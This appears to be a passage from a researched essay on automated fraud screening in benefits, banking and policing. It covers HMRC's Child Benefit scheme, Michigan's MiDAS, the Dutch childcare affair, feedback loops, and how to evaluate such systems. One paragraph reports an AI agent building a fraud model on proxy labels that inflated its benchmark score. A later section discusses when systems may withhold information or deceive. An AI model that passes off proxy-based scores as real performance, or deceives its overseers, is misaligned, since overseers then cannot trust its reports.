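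HMRC first ran a pilot in 2024 on a random sample of 200,000 claimants, which produced 4,183 matches to investigate. Experienced staff checked payroll records and dropped 527 people who were evidently still working in Britain. HMRC suspended payments to the other 3,656, asked them for proof of residence, and found 61% of them ineligible.

These figures are a real example of the base-rate problem. The matching wrongly flagged about 1,900 of the roughly 198,000 people in the sample whom HMRC didn't find ineligible, a false positive rate of just under 1%. Yet 46% of the matches were wrong, because HMRC confirmed only about 1.1% of the sample as ineligible.

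Between August and October 2025, HMRC expanded the scheme and suspended payments to 23,794 families. It had moved the payroll check to the end of the process because the experienced staff it had planned to use weren't available, and it thought the check too complicated for their temporary replacements. The matches now covered absences over five years instead of one, which HMRC hadn't planned and noticed only later. For travel to most European countries, HMRC sent a 14-page form with more than 70 questions. At a workshop, staff had agreed to drop the early payroll check and lengthen the form, and no senior official was responsible for the whole scheme.

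Many of the families had never left the UK. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* mentions one whose child had a seizure at the departure gate. GB News' *HMRC warning* quotes Tina Pearson, a childminder who lost her payments although she hadn't booked a flight and had no passport. People in Northern Ireland can also fly out and return by road through Ireland. HMRC investigated 826 people there and eventually confirmed that 744 of them were eligible.

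HMRC's chief executive gave Parliament nearly final figures for the whole group in September (Marks, 2026). About 14,400 families were eligible and about 9,300, or 39%, were ineligible, a category that covers mistakes as well as fraud.

When HMRC ran a simplified payroll check in the autumn, it cleared 5,327 families. If it had done this first, about half of the remaining suspensions would have been correct, which is still below the pilot's 61%. HMRC attributes the difference to its later decision to let people confirm their eligibility by phone, and the National Audit Office thinks this probably lowered the standard of evidence. Some of the families HMRC cleared may therefore not have been entitled to the money. HMRC probably also ended payments to some people who were entitled to them, because it stopped paying those who didn't reply. The number it counted as ineligible has fallen by about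 300 since March, as people asked it to reconsider.

Before the expansion, HMRC had estimated that the scheme would affect fewer than 1% of eligible recipients and cause them only a small administrative burden. The percentage was correct, since 14,400 families are about 0.2% of the total, but it didn't measure how often a suspension would be wrong. The burden also wasn't small for a family that lost its income without warning.

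Early results were also misleading, because HMRC could clear eligible families quickly while ineligible ones took months. Only 8% of the cases it had closed by the end of November 2025 were ineligible, but that share reached 41% by the end of February. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* put the number of wrong suspensions at more than 17,000, which was too high. The National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud* put it at over 8,000, apparently leaving out the families cleared by the payroll check.

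HMRC stopped opening new cases at the end of October, apologised, backdated the payments and gave people more time to reply. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, about £63 each. It couldn't tell the auditors the average time families had waited for their money. It estimates that the expanded scheme saved £60 million, compared with the £128 million it had assumed for the first year.

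HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026, put the payroll check back at the beginning, and added ferry and rail data. According to Marks, almost half of the first 650 or so closed cases were ineligible, but HMRC had opened nearly 4,100, so that share may change. Probably the most valuable reform is that families now get at least a month to reply before HMRC suspends payments, so a wrong flag usually means some paperwork rather than lost income.

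### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency had made a harsher version of the same mistake a decade earlier. In October 2013 it introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which used fixed rules to compare claimants' statements with employers' reports. If the two differed, MiDAS sent the claimant an online questionnaire. Someone who didn't answer within ten days could receive a finding of fraud, and many people never saw the questions because they had stopped claiming benefits and no longer checked their accounts.

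Claimants who sued the agency said MiDAS also spread earnings evenly over a quarter. A worker might earn $6,500 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, lose the job and then claim benefits. Averaging would show $500 in every week, so an honest report of no earnings would look like a lie.

Michigan's unemployment agency demanded that people it accused of fraud repay their benefits with interest and a penalty of up to four times the amount, and it could take the money from their wages and tax refunds. It later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings made between 2013 and 2015 and reversed about 70% of them. Charette (2018), in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, reported that the MiDAS software alone had made 40,195 of these findings, of which 85% were wrong. Staff had taken some part in the other 22,589, and 44% of those were wrong.

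The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings in 2015. In 2022, seven years later, Michigan's Supreme Court ruled that claimants could seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional rights, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands, parents receive childcare benefit in advance and settle the final amount later. For years the tax administration demanded a whole year's benefit back from parents who had made a small mistake or couldn't document their share of the costs. Many owed tens of thousands of euros. Officials also accused parents of deliberate wrongdoing on little evidence, which stopped them from getting a payment plan.

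From 2013, the Dutch tax administration used a machine learning model to choose childcare benefit applications for manual checks. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model was trained on past examples of correct and incorrect applications, and its inputs included whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. Officials who reviewed high-scoring applications were not told why the scores were high. In 2021, the data protection regulator fined the administration €2.75 million for its discriminatory use of nationality data.

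The model was only one cause of the affair, which people often describe as an algorithm scandal. Officials also investigated whole groups of parents because they suspected a particular childcare agency, and the country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing repayments until 2019. A more accurate model would have sent fewer innocent parents into that process, but it would not have made the process fairer.

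A Dutch parliamentary inquiry published *Unprecedented Injustice* in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later. Before resigning, it had promised €30,000 to each affected parent, and more to those with larger losses. By 2025 the state had recognised around 40,000 parents as victims, and many were still waiting for full compensation.

### South Africa's relief grant

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month, about $23, to adults with little or no income. The state vets applicants by matching their details against government databases, such as tax and unemployment insurance records, and asking banks how much money entered their accounts that month. Anyone who received more than R624 fails.

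The state would need an income limit even if everyone were honest, but it could then ask people what they earned. The bank check exists because some people might lie, and the Treasury defended it in court as a safeguard against fraud and waste.

Money entering an account is a weak proxy for income. As Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) points out, a deposit might be a temporary loan or money the applicant is holding for someone else. The databases could also list people under jobs or studies that had ended. Applicants who appealed couldn't submit new evidence, so they had no way to explain a deposit or correct an old record.

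The High Court ruled in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025) that the bank and database checks were unconstitutional. The judge accepted that a programme of this size faces a serious risk of abuse, but held that the state can't shut out eligible people to save money. Both sides agreed that the databases were unreliable. The government also conceded that its appeal process was too narrow, which undermined the Treasury's argument that appeals would correct mistakes.

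Nobody has measured the error rate well. The claimants relied on a 2021 research estimate that the state was wrongly rejecting 35% of eligible people, or 4.5 million out of 13 million. The researchers inferred this partly from the age of the unemployment data and how often people change jobs, rather than by checking individual cases. Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022, when the state tightened the vetting, but it also lowered the income limit that month from R595 to R350. Some of the people who lost the grant no longer met the rules, so the fall doesn't measure wrongful rejections either.

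The government defends the system, and its social development department has called bank verification "one of the most effective and accurate mechanisms" for checking an applicant's means (Daily Maverick, 2026). On appeal, the state argued that complying with the whole ruling, which also covers the size of the grant, could cost up to R139 billion a year, according to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*. In reply, the claimants cited a 33% database error rate and a 99% rejection rate for internal appeals (allAfrica, 2026).

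The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and had not ruled by 25 November, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026). About 8 million people receive the SRD grant. In *SRD appeal hearing set for 25 August* (Institute for Economic Justice, 2026), one of the claimants alleges that the Treasury is meanwhile pushing the benefits agency to apply similar checks to grants for children, older people and people with disabilities.

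### Fraud has innocent victims too

Weak screening would also hurt innocent people. Criminals stole about £1.17 billion from British bank customers in 2024, according to the industry body UK Finance, and some victims never recover their savings. Michigan's unemployment system later let too many fraudulent claims through. The consulting firm Deloitte estimated that the state may have lost up to $8.5 billion to fraud in roughly the first 18 months of the pandemic. Some of the money went to criminals who claimed in other people's names, which could block the real person's claim.

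Targeted screening can also spare most people a check. HMRC's alternative was to ask all Child Benefit claimants to reconfirm their eligibility regularly, which would have meant paperwork for nearly seven million families. In the pilot, 61% of enquiries based on travel data found an ineligible claim, compared with 50% in HMRC's other Child Benefit checks and around 40% in its earlier checks on tax credits.

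Better models can reduce wrongful flags without letting more fraud through. The 2017 card fraud study tested its model on 1.85 million payments and cut false positives by 54% compared with the bank's existing method. The reduction came from adding information about each customer's usual behaviour, so that a payment that would be unusual for one customer didn't look suspicious when it was normal for another.

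Banning screening would be a poor response to these cases. In HMRC's scheme, the same matches did far less harm when staff checked payroll records first and families could reply before losing money, and neither step gives fraudsters useful information.

### What human review adds

HMRC suspended 23,794 payments. It told the National Audit Office that it didn't use automated decisions and that staff had suspended each payment manually. But those staff no longer had the payroll check, so they had little other evidence to compare with the travel record. Reviewers can correct a mistaken flag only if they have other evidence and the time and authority to act on it.

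Michigan's figures suggest that human involvement can help. Findings in which staff took part were wrong about half as often as those MiDAS made alone, although the comparison is imperfect because the agency may have sent different kinds of cases to its staff. Even with staff involved, 44% of findings were wrong, which is a terrible error rate for accusations of fraud.

People may defer to a flag because they trust the computer or because the flag fits a stereotype. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three studies in the Netherlands in which participants followed an algorithm's advice no more readily than a human expert's. In one study, the 904 participants were more likely to follow advice that matched an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. This pattern didn't recur among 1,345 civil servants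 tested soon after the childcare benefits affair, perhaps because the scandal had made them more careful. A reviewer who questions flags against some groups but accepts them against others could reduce the number of errors while making them less equal across groups.

Institutions can also push reviewers to defer to the system, as ICE did with its face-matching app. Heavy workloads have a similar effect. The agency in the calculation would need about 13 full-time employees to give each of its 65,000 flags a 20-minute review. With only three, each review would last less than five minutes. Reviewers may also have to justify clearing someone but not confirming a flag.

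Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight the policies expect. Green argues that requiring a human reviewer can therefore make a flawed system seem legitimate without fixing it.

Operators often argue that their system works because reviewers rarely overturn its flags. A low overturn rate could also mean that reviewers uphold whatever flags they see, or that the rules prevent them from considering new evidence, as in the South African appeals. An agency could test for this by adding claims it knows to be honest to the reviewers' caseload and counting how many they clear.

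## How enforcement grows beyond the evidence

Reviewers can clear people whom a system wrongly flags, but they can't tell an agency whether it should flag so many people. The answer depends on how the agency weighs false accusations against missed fraud, and on what it can learn from its past cases. An agency can misjudge both without meaning to be harsh, and may then investigate more people each year without evidence that more of them are guilty.

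### What over-enforcement is

Over-enforcement means flagging, investigating or punishing people more than an operator could justify if it fully counted the harm to innocent people. Strict enforcement isn't always over-enforcement. Suppose a check takes an honest claimant two minutes and the average fraud costs taxpayers £5,000. An agency could check a thousand honest people for every cheat it caught and still do more good than harm. But if it froze payments during each check, it could be over-enforcing even with far fewer checks.

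Bias, an unjustified difference in how a system treats groups of people, is a different problem from over-enforcement. A system can over-enforce against every group equally. A tax agency that audits very few people, nearly all of them poor, may be biased even though it enforces too little overall.

### When the operator bears only part of the cost

Suppose a model gives each claim a calibrated probability of fraud, $p$. Calibrated means that about 30% of the claims scored at 0.3 really are fraudulent, and likewise for every other score. Let $C_{FP}$ be the cost of a false positive and $C_{FN}$ the cost of a missed fraud. Flagging a claim has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$, because the claimant is innocent with probability $1-p$. Letting it through has an expected cost of $p\,C_{FN}$. Flagging is worthwhile when letting the claim through would cost more:

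$$p\,C_{FN} > (1-p)\,C_{FP} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

If a false accusation costs £1,000 and a missed fraud costs £500, the agency should flag only claims that are at least 67% likely to be fraudulent (1,000/1,500). But the accused person bears most of the £1,000. If the agency bears only £50 of it, perhaps as staff time spent reversing the mistake, it minimises its own costs by flagging every claim that is at least 9% likely to be fraudulent (50/550).

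If an agency flags 100 claims that each have a 10% chance of being fraudulent, it stops ten frauds worth £5,000 in total and spends £4,500 on its 90 mistakes, for a net gain of £500. The 90 innocent people together lose £85,500. The model's probabilities are already perfectly accurate, so better calibration wouldn't help.

A low threshold doesn't prove over-enforcement. If the total cost of a false flag to everyone were only £50, 0.09 would be the right threshold. An operator can also under-enforce. A bank that could pass all its fraud losses on to merchants would have little reason to flag anything.

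### Why missed fraud gets more attention

Governments publish estimates of total fraud, including fraud that goes undetected. HMRC put fraud and error in Child Benefit at £270 million in 2024–25, or 2% of spending. An innocent person appears in the figures only if they successfully challenge the decision against them. If they give up, they look the same in the records as a fraudster who was caught.

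HMRC's travel-data scheme shows how this affects an agency's view of its own work. The National Audit Office found that HMRC's performance measures focused on compliance and gave little evidence of claimants' experiences. HMRC pointed out to the auditors that complaints and compensation had stayed low. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation, about 22 pence for each of the 14,400 eligible families whose payments it had suspended. If compensation were HMRC's only cost from a wrong suspension, the formula would justify suspending almost anyone.

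Savings targets add to the imbalance. The scheme's pilot had only 15 investigators, according to Civil Service World's *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown*. The government then funded 180 new staff for a wider programme of childcare and Child Benefit checks, which HMRC expected to save a net £355 million by 2029–30. HMRC also forecast that the travel-data scheme would return £14 for every £1 spent, while the Treasury and Cabinet Office usually look for at least £3. Targets like these reward an agency for stopping payments, and it may count the lost payments as a saving even when an eligible family gives up and loses its benefit.

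The target doesn't fully explain why HMRC postponed its payroll check. The auditors blamed weak governance rather than a deliberate decision to sacrifice families' income, but the postponement still saved HMRC work at the families' expense. Dunton (2026) reports in *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud* that the auditors recommended HMRC state how much risk it will accept in such schemes, so that staff can apply the same standard. That would at least make officials choose a trade-off openly.

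### Learning only from investigated cases

To set the right threshold, an operator would still need accurate probabilities, which its own records may not provide. An agency usually learns whether a claim was fraudulent only if it investigates. This problem is called selective labels, because the operator's earlier choices determine which cases have a known outcome, or label. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) gives the example of bail, where a court can find out whether a defendant would fail to return only if a judge releases that person. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) notes that medical researchers have studied a similar problem, called verification bias, since at least 1983. If doctors give the definitive test only to some patients, they can misjudge how accurate a cheaper test is.

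A claim with no recorded fraud may be honest, or nobody may have checked it. *Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes and Multilayer Networks* (2026) therefore treats such claims as unlabelled, which is better than training a model as if every unchecked claim were honest. But the method assumes that every fraud is equally likely to go unrecorded, which is false if an agency checks some groups more than others.

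Good test results can hide the problem. *Argo-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on simulated company data, includes a task in which the agent has to find couriers who steal orders. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra treated past decisions as the truth, counting a courier as a thief if the company's old risk software had deactivated the account or staff had confirmed a theft. The model it built scored 0.932 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is a perfect ranking. That score measures how well the model agreed with the old decisions, not whether it would find thieves the company had always missed. Astra described its labels as proxies, and the task's instructions had recommended them, so the result isn't evidence that Astra would have chosen them unprompted.

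### How a false difference lasts

An operator creates a feedback loop when it trains a model on cases that earlier predictions led it to investigate. Suppose a benefits agency checks 1,000 claims a year across two districts, North and South, and one claim in ten is fraudulent in each. Last year it happened to check 600 claims in North and 400 in South, so it found 60 frauds in North and 40 in South.

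If the agency divides its checks in proportion to past detections, it again makes 600 in North and 400 in South, and finds 60 and 40 frauds. If it sends every check to the district with more recorded fraud, it finds 100 frauds a year in North and none in South. The table gives total detections in each district, with North's share in brackets.

| | Checks follow past detections | All checks go to the leading district |
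|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 and 40 (60%) | 60 and 40 (60%) |
| After one year | 120 and 80 (60%) | 160 and 40 (80%) |
| After two years | 180 and 120 (60%) | 260 and 40 (87%) |
| After three years | 240 and 160 (60%) | 360 and 40 (90%) |

If an agency allocates checks in proportion to past detections, it preserves a difference that was never real. If it concentrates checks where past detections were highest, the difference grows every year. In both cases the agency gathers more data and seems to have more evidence for its belief. It could discover the mistake by dividing detections by checks, since 60 detections in 600 checks and 40 in 400 are both a rate of 10%.

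A police modeller described a feedback loop to Veale and colleagues. The modeller's force had very few reports of human trafficking. After a tip-off, officers investigated car washes, which they had rarely done before, and found cases. The force's model then predicted trafficking only at car washes, and the modeller said the force had built a model that "tell[s] us where car washes are".

At one tax agency that researchers studied, auditors used a model's output to choose whom to investigate, and the fraud they found became training data for later models. An auditor who distrusts a certain trade could therefore lead later models to rate that trade as riskier, and the next auditor might take the rating as independent confirmation.

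*Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) describes the same problem in insurance. Insurers commonly investigate the claims with the highest predicted probability of fraud. In a simulation of 1,000 investigations, this strategy kept selecting the same kind of claim, and its estimates of what predicts fraud converged on the wrong values. A partly random strategy that still favoured high-probability claims produced correct estimates. The simulation used artificial data and a simple model whose form matched the data, so it shows that the usual strategy can fail but not how often it does.

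### Feedback in police data

The best-known experiment on these loops is Lum and Isaac's *To predict and serve?* (2016). They ran an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sold crime forecasts to American police, on records of drug crime in Oakland, California. Survey data suggested that people of different races used drugs at roughly equal rates. But the algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, because police had recorded far more drug crime in some neighbourhoods than in others.

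That result came from the existing records. To test for a feedback loop, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to the data for later forecasts. The algorithm then assigned a growing share of predicted crime to the places it had already selected.

Critics objected that PredPol didn't forecast drug crime and that people don't always use drugs where they live. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, Lum replied that the loop would appear even if the drug-use estimates were wrong. This is correct, but the loop depends on the extra 20%, which was assumed rather than measured.

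Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explained the loop with a mathematical model. An urn holds red balls for area A and black balls for area B, in numbers that match each area's recorded crimes. Each day a police force draws a ball, puts it back and sends its one officer to the area that matches its colour. If the officer discovers a crime, the force adds another ball of the same colour.

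When both areas have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a random value whose probabilities depend only on the starting numbers. If the urn starts with 60 red balls and 40 black ones, the share averages 60% red, however long the process runs. The result is worse when the rates differ even slightly. If 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B uncover a crime, the force eventually sends its officer only to B, although patrols in proportion to crime would give B about 52% of the visits.

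Crimes that residents report don't depend on where the officer goes, so including them weakens the loop. In the model, the loop still persists as long as the force also counts crimes its officers discover.

Ensign and colleagues correct the record by discarding some of the crimes officers discover. If an officer visits area A on 90% of days and area B on 10%, the force ignores 90% of the crimes the officer discovers in A and 10% of those in B. If crime rates are equal, both areas then add crimes to the record at the same rate, since 0.9 × 0.1 equals 0.1 × 0.9. They tested this with figures for two Oakland areas, where estimated drug use implied that the area with more of it should get 56.7% of patrols. Using only officers' discoveries, the uncorrected model sent every patrol there, while the corrected one settled near that share. The correction assumes that officers discover crime at its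 true rate wherever they go, so it can't fix a record skewed by officers searching some people more aggressively than others.

Newer work suggests that predictive software is not the only cause of feedback loops in policing. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore to compare PredPol's method with hot-spot policing, an older approach that sends officers wherever recorded crime is densest. Both methods developed feedback loops. PredPol's method was the most accurate in seven of the eight settings they tried, and it divided police most evenly between Black and white neighbourhoods in five.

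They also concluded that the predictive system amplified bias faster, so its advantage might not last. But one of their measures, the racial gap in average police numbers, changed fastest under a simple hot-spot method in five of the eight settings. In some runs the drift was towards white neighbourhoods. A feedback loop can therefore enlarge whatever difference is in the record, and a city can't assume its own system will behave as the one in Oakland did.

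### The Los Angeles trial

All of these police results come from simulations. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) provides the main field evidence, using a randomised trial in three Los Angeles police divisions between 2011 and 2013. Each day officers received a map with 20 target boxes, each 500 feet square. An algorithm chose the boxes on some days and a police analyst chose them on others, and the officers didn't know which.

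The ethnic make-up of the people arrested didn't differ significantly between days when the algorithm picked the boxes and the comparison days, either across the divisions or inside the boxes. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled when the algorithm picked them, but it had also picked places with more crime. Arrests per crime stayed about the same in two divisions and fell from 14.9% to 8.5% in the third. Total arrests across the divisions didn't rise.

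This is good evidence that a forecasting system doesn't have to make arrests more unequal than they already are. The trial can't show whether the existing pattern was fair, because it compared the algorithm with analysts working in the same police force. It also didn't measure stops and searches that ended without an arrest. Two of the researchers, Brantingham and Mohler, had helped found PredPol.

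The trial was also a weak test for feedback. The algorithm used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which mostly come from victims, so officers' own discoveries had little influence on it. Brantingham and colleagues warn that pessimism may be justified if a system uses arrests or crimes that officers have more discretion to pursue. Semsar and colleagues point out that the trial didn't examine where police become concentrated after the algorithm has been used for a long time. Alternating the maps from day to day would make such an effect hard to detect, because crimes recorded on days using either map could affect later versions of both.

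### From serious cases to minor ones

Enforcement also grows when an operator uses a tool built for serious cases on minor ones. Phone trackers, which imitate a mobile phone mast to locate a handset, began as military and intelligence equipment. In 2015 a Baltimore detective testified that the city's police had used one about 4,300 times since 2007. Their targets included petty thieves as well as murder suspects. The department had promised the FBI to keep the device secret, so judges and the public had little chance to notice the change. The trackers aren't AI, but an operator can widen the use of a fraud model or a face-matching tool in the same way, and more cheaply.

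If a false accusation still costs £1,000 but missing a minor offence costs £100 instead of £500, the threshold formula gives 0.91 rather than 0.67. An operator that keeps the old threshold over-enforces even if the model is just as accurate on minor cases.

An operator can also widen a search within one kind of case, as HMRC did when it extended its search of travel records from one year to five. In September 2026 Marks told Parliament that the scheme would save less than the roughly £350 million forecast in 2024. To make up some of the difference, HMRC was considering a longer search period. It promised not to open cases about absences from before a claim began, and to avoid investigating people twice for the same reason. A longer search may well find real overpayments, but HMRC justified it by the shortfall in savings rather than by new evidence about how many families were ineligible.

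### What holds enforcement back

Operators also face pressure to enforce less. Investigations take staff time and, as Revelas and colleagues note, can also annoy an insurer's customers. A shop that rejects good orders loses sales, and a bank that blocks too many genuine payments may lose customers to a rival. Benefit claimants and people stopped by the police can't go elsewhere, so this pressure is weakest in the public sector.

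Complaints can lead to quick changes. HMRC handled more than 22,500 calls about its scheme, and newspapers reported on families who had lost money. HMRC changed its process within two to four weeks of the first signs of trouble, and when it restarted the scheme, it opened at most 50 new cases a week, then 100. But these families could see that their payments had stopped, whereas many people in Michigan never saw the questionnaire that preceded their fraud findings.

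A shortage of investigators can protect innocent people by forcing an agency to concentrate on its strongest cases, but it doesn't always. HMRC responded to its shortage by postponing the check that would have cleared thousands of families. If software can open a case and send the accusation by itself, staff time no longer limits the number of accusations.

Some effects of enforcement also weaken a feedback loop. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a hospital that predicts which patients will need to return and gives them extra care, so that they don't. A patrol that deters burglars could likewise reduce recorded crime in the area and lead the model to send fewer officers there. This applies more to burglary than to drug possession, which is recorded mainly when police find it.

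Operators can correct a loop once they notice it. The head of one city's crime-forecasting project told Veale and colleagues that the model's accuracy "just tanked" in its first four weeks, as patrols pushed crime elsewhere. The team began retraining it every two or three weeks and gave it data on where officers had gone and what they had done. By the third update the model had started to recover.

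### The records that would show drift

That team could repair its model because it knew where the police had been. The agency with two districts would need a similar record of where it had looked for fraud to see that North and South have equal fraud rates, because a list of detections alone makes North look worse. An operator has to record how many flags it later reversed, and what happened to the people flagged in the meantime, to detect whether it has misjudged the harm its errors cause. It also has to record each change in the system's threshold and purpose to detect widening use.

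An exemption can remove the duty to keep these records, as the EU AI Act's exemption for banks' fraud models does. A bank may keep them anyway, and its financial supervisors may ask for them under other laws. But a bank that doesn't count its false positives won't see them rising, and can sincerely report that it has no evidence of a problem.

Outsiders have even less data. The Markup (2021) reported that few independent reviews of predictive policing software had used real data, because the companies hadn't released theirs. This is partly why so much of the debate about feedback depends on simulations.

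Even a system that needs official approval can depart from what was approved if nobody has to report changes. A government board approved HMRC's expansion based on the pilot, but HMRC did not have to tell the board when it later postponed the payroll check.

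## Evaluating alignment when assessed people are presumed adversaries

An agency that records every flag, reversal and change of threshold still needs a standard for judging those records. Most standards for AI were developed for systems that serve their users. A fraud detector mostly assesses people it doesn't serve, some of whom want it to fail. An evaluator therefore has to decide whose interests count before choosing what to measure.

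### Whom the system should serve

Much of evaluating an ordinary AI assistant is finding out whether its user got what they wanted. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the AI company Anthropic says it wants its assistant to be helpful to the people it works with or for, and to society, without being deceptive.

A benefits claimant isn't the user of the fraud model that scores her. If developers surveyed the people their model assesses, those people might prefer a version that approved every claim, including false ones. If developers rewarded full candour, the model would reveal to a thief which spending limit led to his detection. Developers therefore can't measure alignment by how satisfied the assessed people are, or by how helpful and candid the model is towards them. However, a chatbot that screens its own users for misuse also has to help them.

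The operator's satisfaction isn't enough either. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) objects that aligning an AI agent with a single actor ignores harm to third parties. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) describes a scheme by Gabriel and Keeling with four parties: the AI system, its user, its developer and society. In a fraud check, the user is the bank or agency, so the assessed person counts only as a member of society. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) gives that person a more direct claim by counting everyone a system affects as a stakeholder. It treats alignment as a negotiation among people whose values may conflict.

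A thief has a legitimate interest in a fair hearing and a proportionate punishment, but not in keeping stolen money. Respecting those legitimate interests doesn't give thieves a say in how well fraud detection works. An innocent person also has an interest in not being treated as a thief.

### Three tests that can come apart

An evaluator can divide the question into three tests:

- **Service to the operator:** whether the system does what the operator wants at a cost it accepts.
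- **Service to the public purpose:** whether the system advances the goal that justifies running it, such as getting benefits to the people entitled to them and to nobody else.
- **Fair treatment of the innocent:** how often the system harms innocent people, how badly, whether they can put it right, and whether some groups bear more of the harm without good reason.

A hypothetical benefits agency has a budget that depends on how many payments it stops. It writes to the claimants its model flags, asks for documents within 14 days, and stops paying anyone who doesn't reply. It then trains the model on past cases, counting every stopped payment as fraud. The model gets good at finding people who don't answer letters, such as people who are in hospital, have just moved or struggle to read. Professional fraudsters have forged papers ready and reply within two days, so their payments continue and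 the training data doesn't count them as fraud.

One year the model flags 1,000 claims and the agency stops 600 payments, of which 30 were fraudulent. At £3,000 each, the agency reports savings of £1.8 million. Because it counts every stopped payment as fraud, it puts the model's precision at 60%. The system serves its operator very well but fails the other two tests, since £1.71 million of the savings came from 570 people who were entitled to the money, and most of the fraud continues. A more accurate model would make things worse, because it would more reliably find the people who don't reply.

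A card-fraud detector might save customers far more than it costs them, yet make most of its mistakes on people whose bank records and identity documents spell their names differently. It would serve the public purpose but treat some innocent people unfairly. A system that flagged nobody would never wrong an innocent person, but it would catch no fraud. Evaluators should report the three results separately, because a combined score would let savings offset wrongful accusations. If catching more fraud means harming more innocent people, an evaluator can measure the trade-off, but someone politically accountable has to decide whether to accept it.

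### Accuracy and robustness against people who adapt

Developers usually measure accuracy on a test set, a fixed collection of cases with known answers. A fraud test set becomes outdated as fraudsters change their methods, whereas a test set of X-rays can stay useful for years because tumours don't adapt to avoid detection.

Take the agency that screened a million claims, caught 80% of the 20,000 frauds and wrongly flagged 49,000 honest people. Suppose half the fraudsters switch to a method that the system catches only 20% of the time. The system would then catch 10,000 frauds instead of 16,000, or 50%, though it would still catch 80% of those in the old test set. Its precision would fall from about 25% to 17%.

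Honest people's circumstances change too. A modeller in a justice ministry told Veale and colleagues that changes in sentencing brought different sorts of people into prison, which affected the ministry's predictions of reoffending. Software for detecting "concept drift" can warn that new cases no longer resemble the old ones, but it can't easily distinguish criminals adapting from ordinary life changing. An operator that assumes criminals have adapted will tighten its system against people who have done nothing wrong.

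Robustness normally means that a system keeps working when its inputs are noisy or someone tampers with them. In adversarial use, a developer can increase robustness in ways that harm innocent people. If spammers misspell telltale words and a developer responds by treating misspellings as suspicious, the filter catches more disguised spam but also blocks more genuine messages from people writing in a second language. An evaluator who counted only the evasions stopped would see only an improvement. Evaluators therefore need to report each measure of resistance to evasion with a false positive rate, measured at the same threshold on honest cases that resemble the evaders' disguises.

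### When a system may withhold or deceive

An institution can honestly withhold a reason as long as it doesn't give a false one. A bank can truthfully tell a customer that it is checking a payment and can't discuss the details. If it blames a technical fault, an innocent customer will wait for a repair instead of sending proof that the money was a gift.

Some security tools work only by deceiving people. A bank might create a decoy account with an invented owner and balance, and watch for anyone who tries to move money out of it. This deception is easier to defend than the false technical fault because genuine customers have no reason to touch the account and lose nothing by believing it is real. They may still reach it by accident, such as by mistyping an account number, so the bank should count how often that happens and shouldn't treat contact with the decoy as proof of theft.

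A fake advice service that encouraged claimants to exaggerate their rent would be much harder to justify. It could persuade people who would otherwise have claimed honestly to lie, so the agency would be creating some of the fraud it caught.

None of this permits deceiving the people who oversee the system. There can sometimes be a good reason to withhold information from staff, as when the British benefits department doesn't tell reviewers why a case reached them. But managers, inspectors and courts need a true account of what the system did, including any deception it used.

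### What scores mean, and whether people can contest them

Evasion can also spoil a model's calibration. Suppose a calibrated model gives 100 claims a score of 0.3, and 30 of them are fraudulent. If 20 of the fraudsters then learn how to get a score of 0.1, only 10 of the remaining 80 claims are fraudulent, or 12.5%. The score still implies 30%, so it overstates the risk of fraud for the 70 honest claimants. Calibration needs regular checks on recent cases, especially if reviewers see the scores or the operator uses them to set penalties.

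A wrongly flagged claimant can't switch to another provider, so an evaluator should also check that she can contest the decision, especially when the operator withholds part of its reasoning. She needs to know roughly what facts the decision is based on and to be able to reach someone who can accept new evidence and change the decision.

A tax agency in the study by Veale and colleagues built a tool that gave call-centre staff an explanation of the decision in each caller's case. Many taxpayers had called to complain because the agency's new model correctly refused deductions that the agency had often allowed by mistake in earlier years. The agency's lead analyst said that it also sometimes justified decisions by showing only the inputs and outputs, but was "not really happy with that as an ongoing strategy".

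Evaluators can test an appeal process by planting a mistake in a tester's record and having the tester try to correct it. They should measure how many testers succeed, how long it takes and how much money the testers would have lost in the meantime.

### Suspicion is not a neutral default

Treating everyone as a possible opponent can seem impartial because the system then favours nobody. Requiring every bank customer to enter a passcode is nearly impartial, because the burden is tiny and nearly equal, and no one takes it as an accusation.

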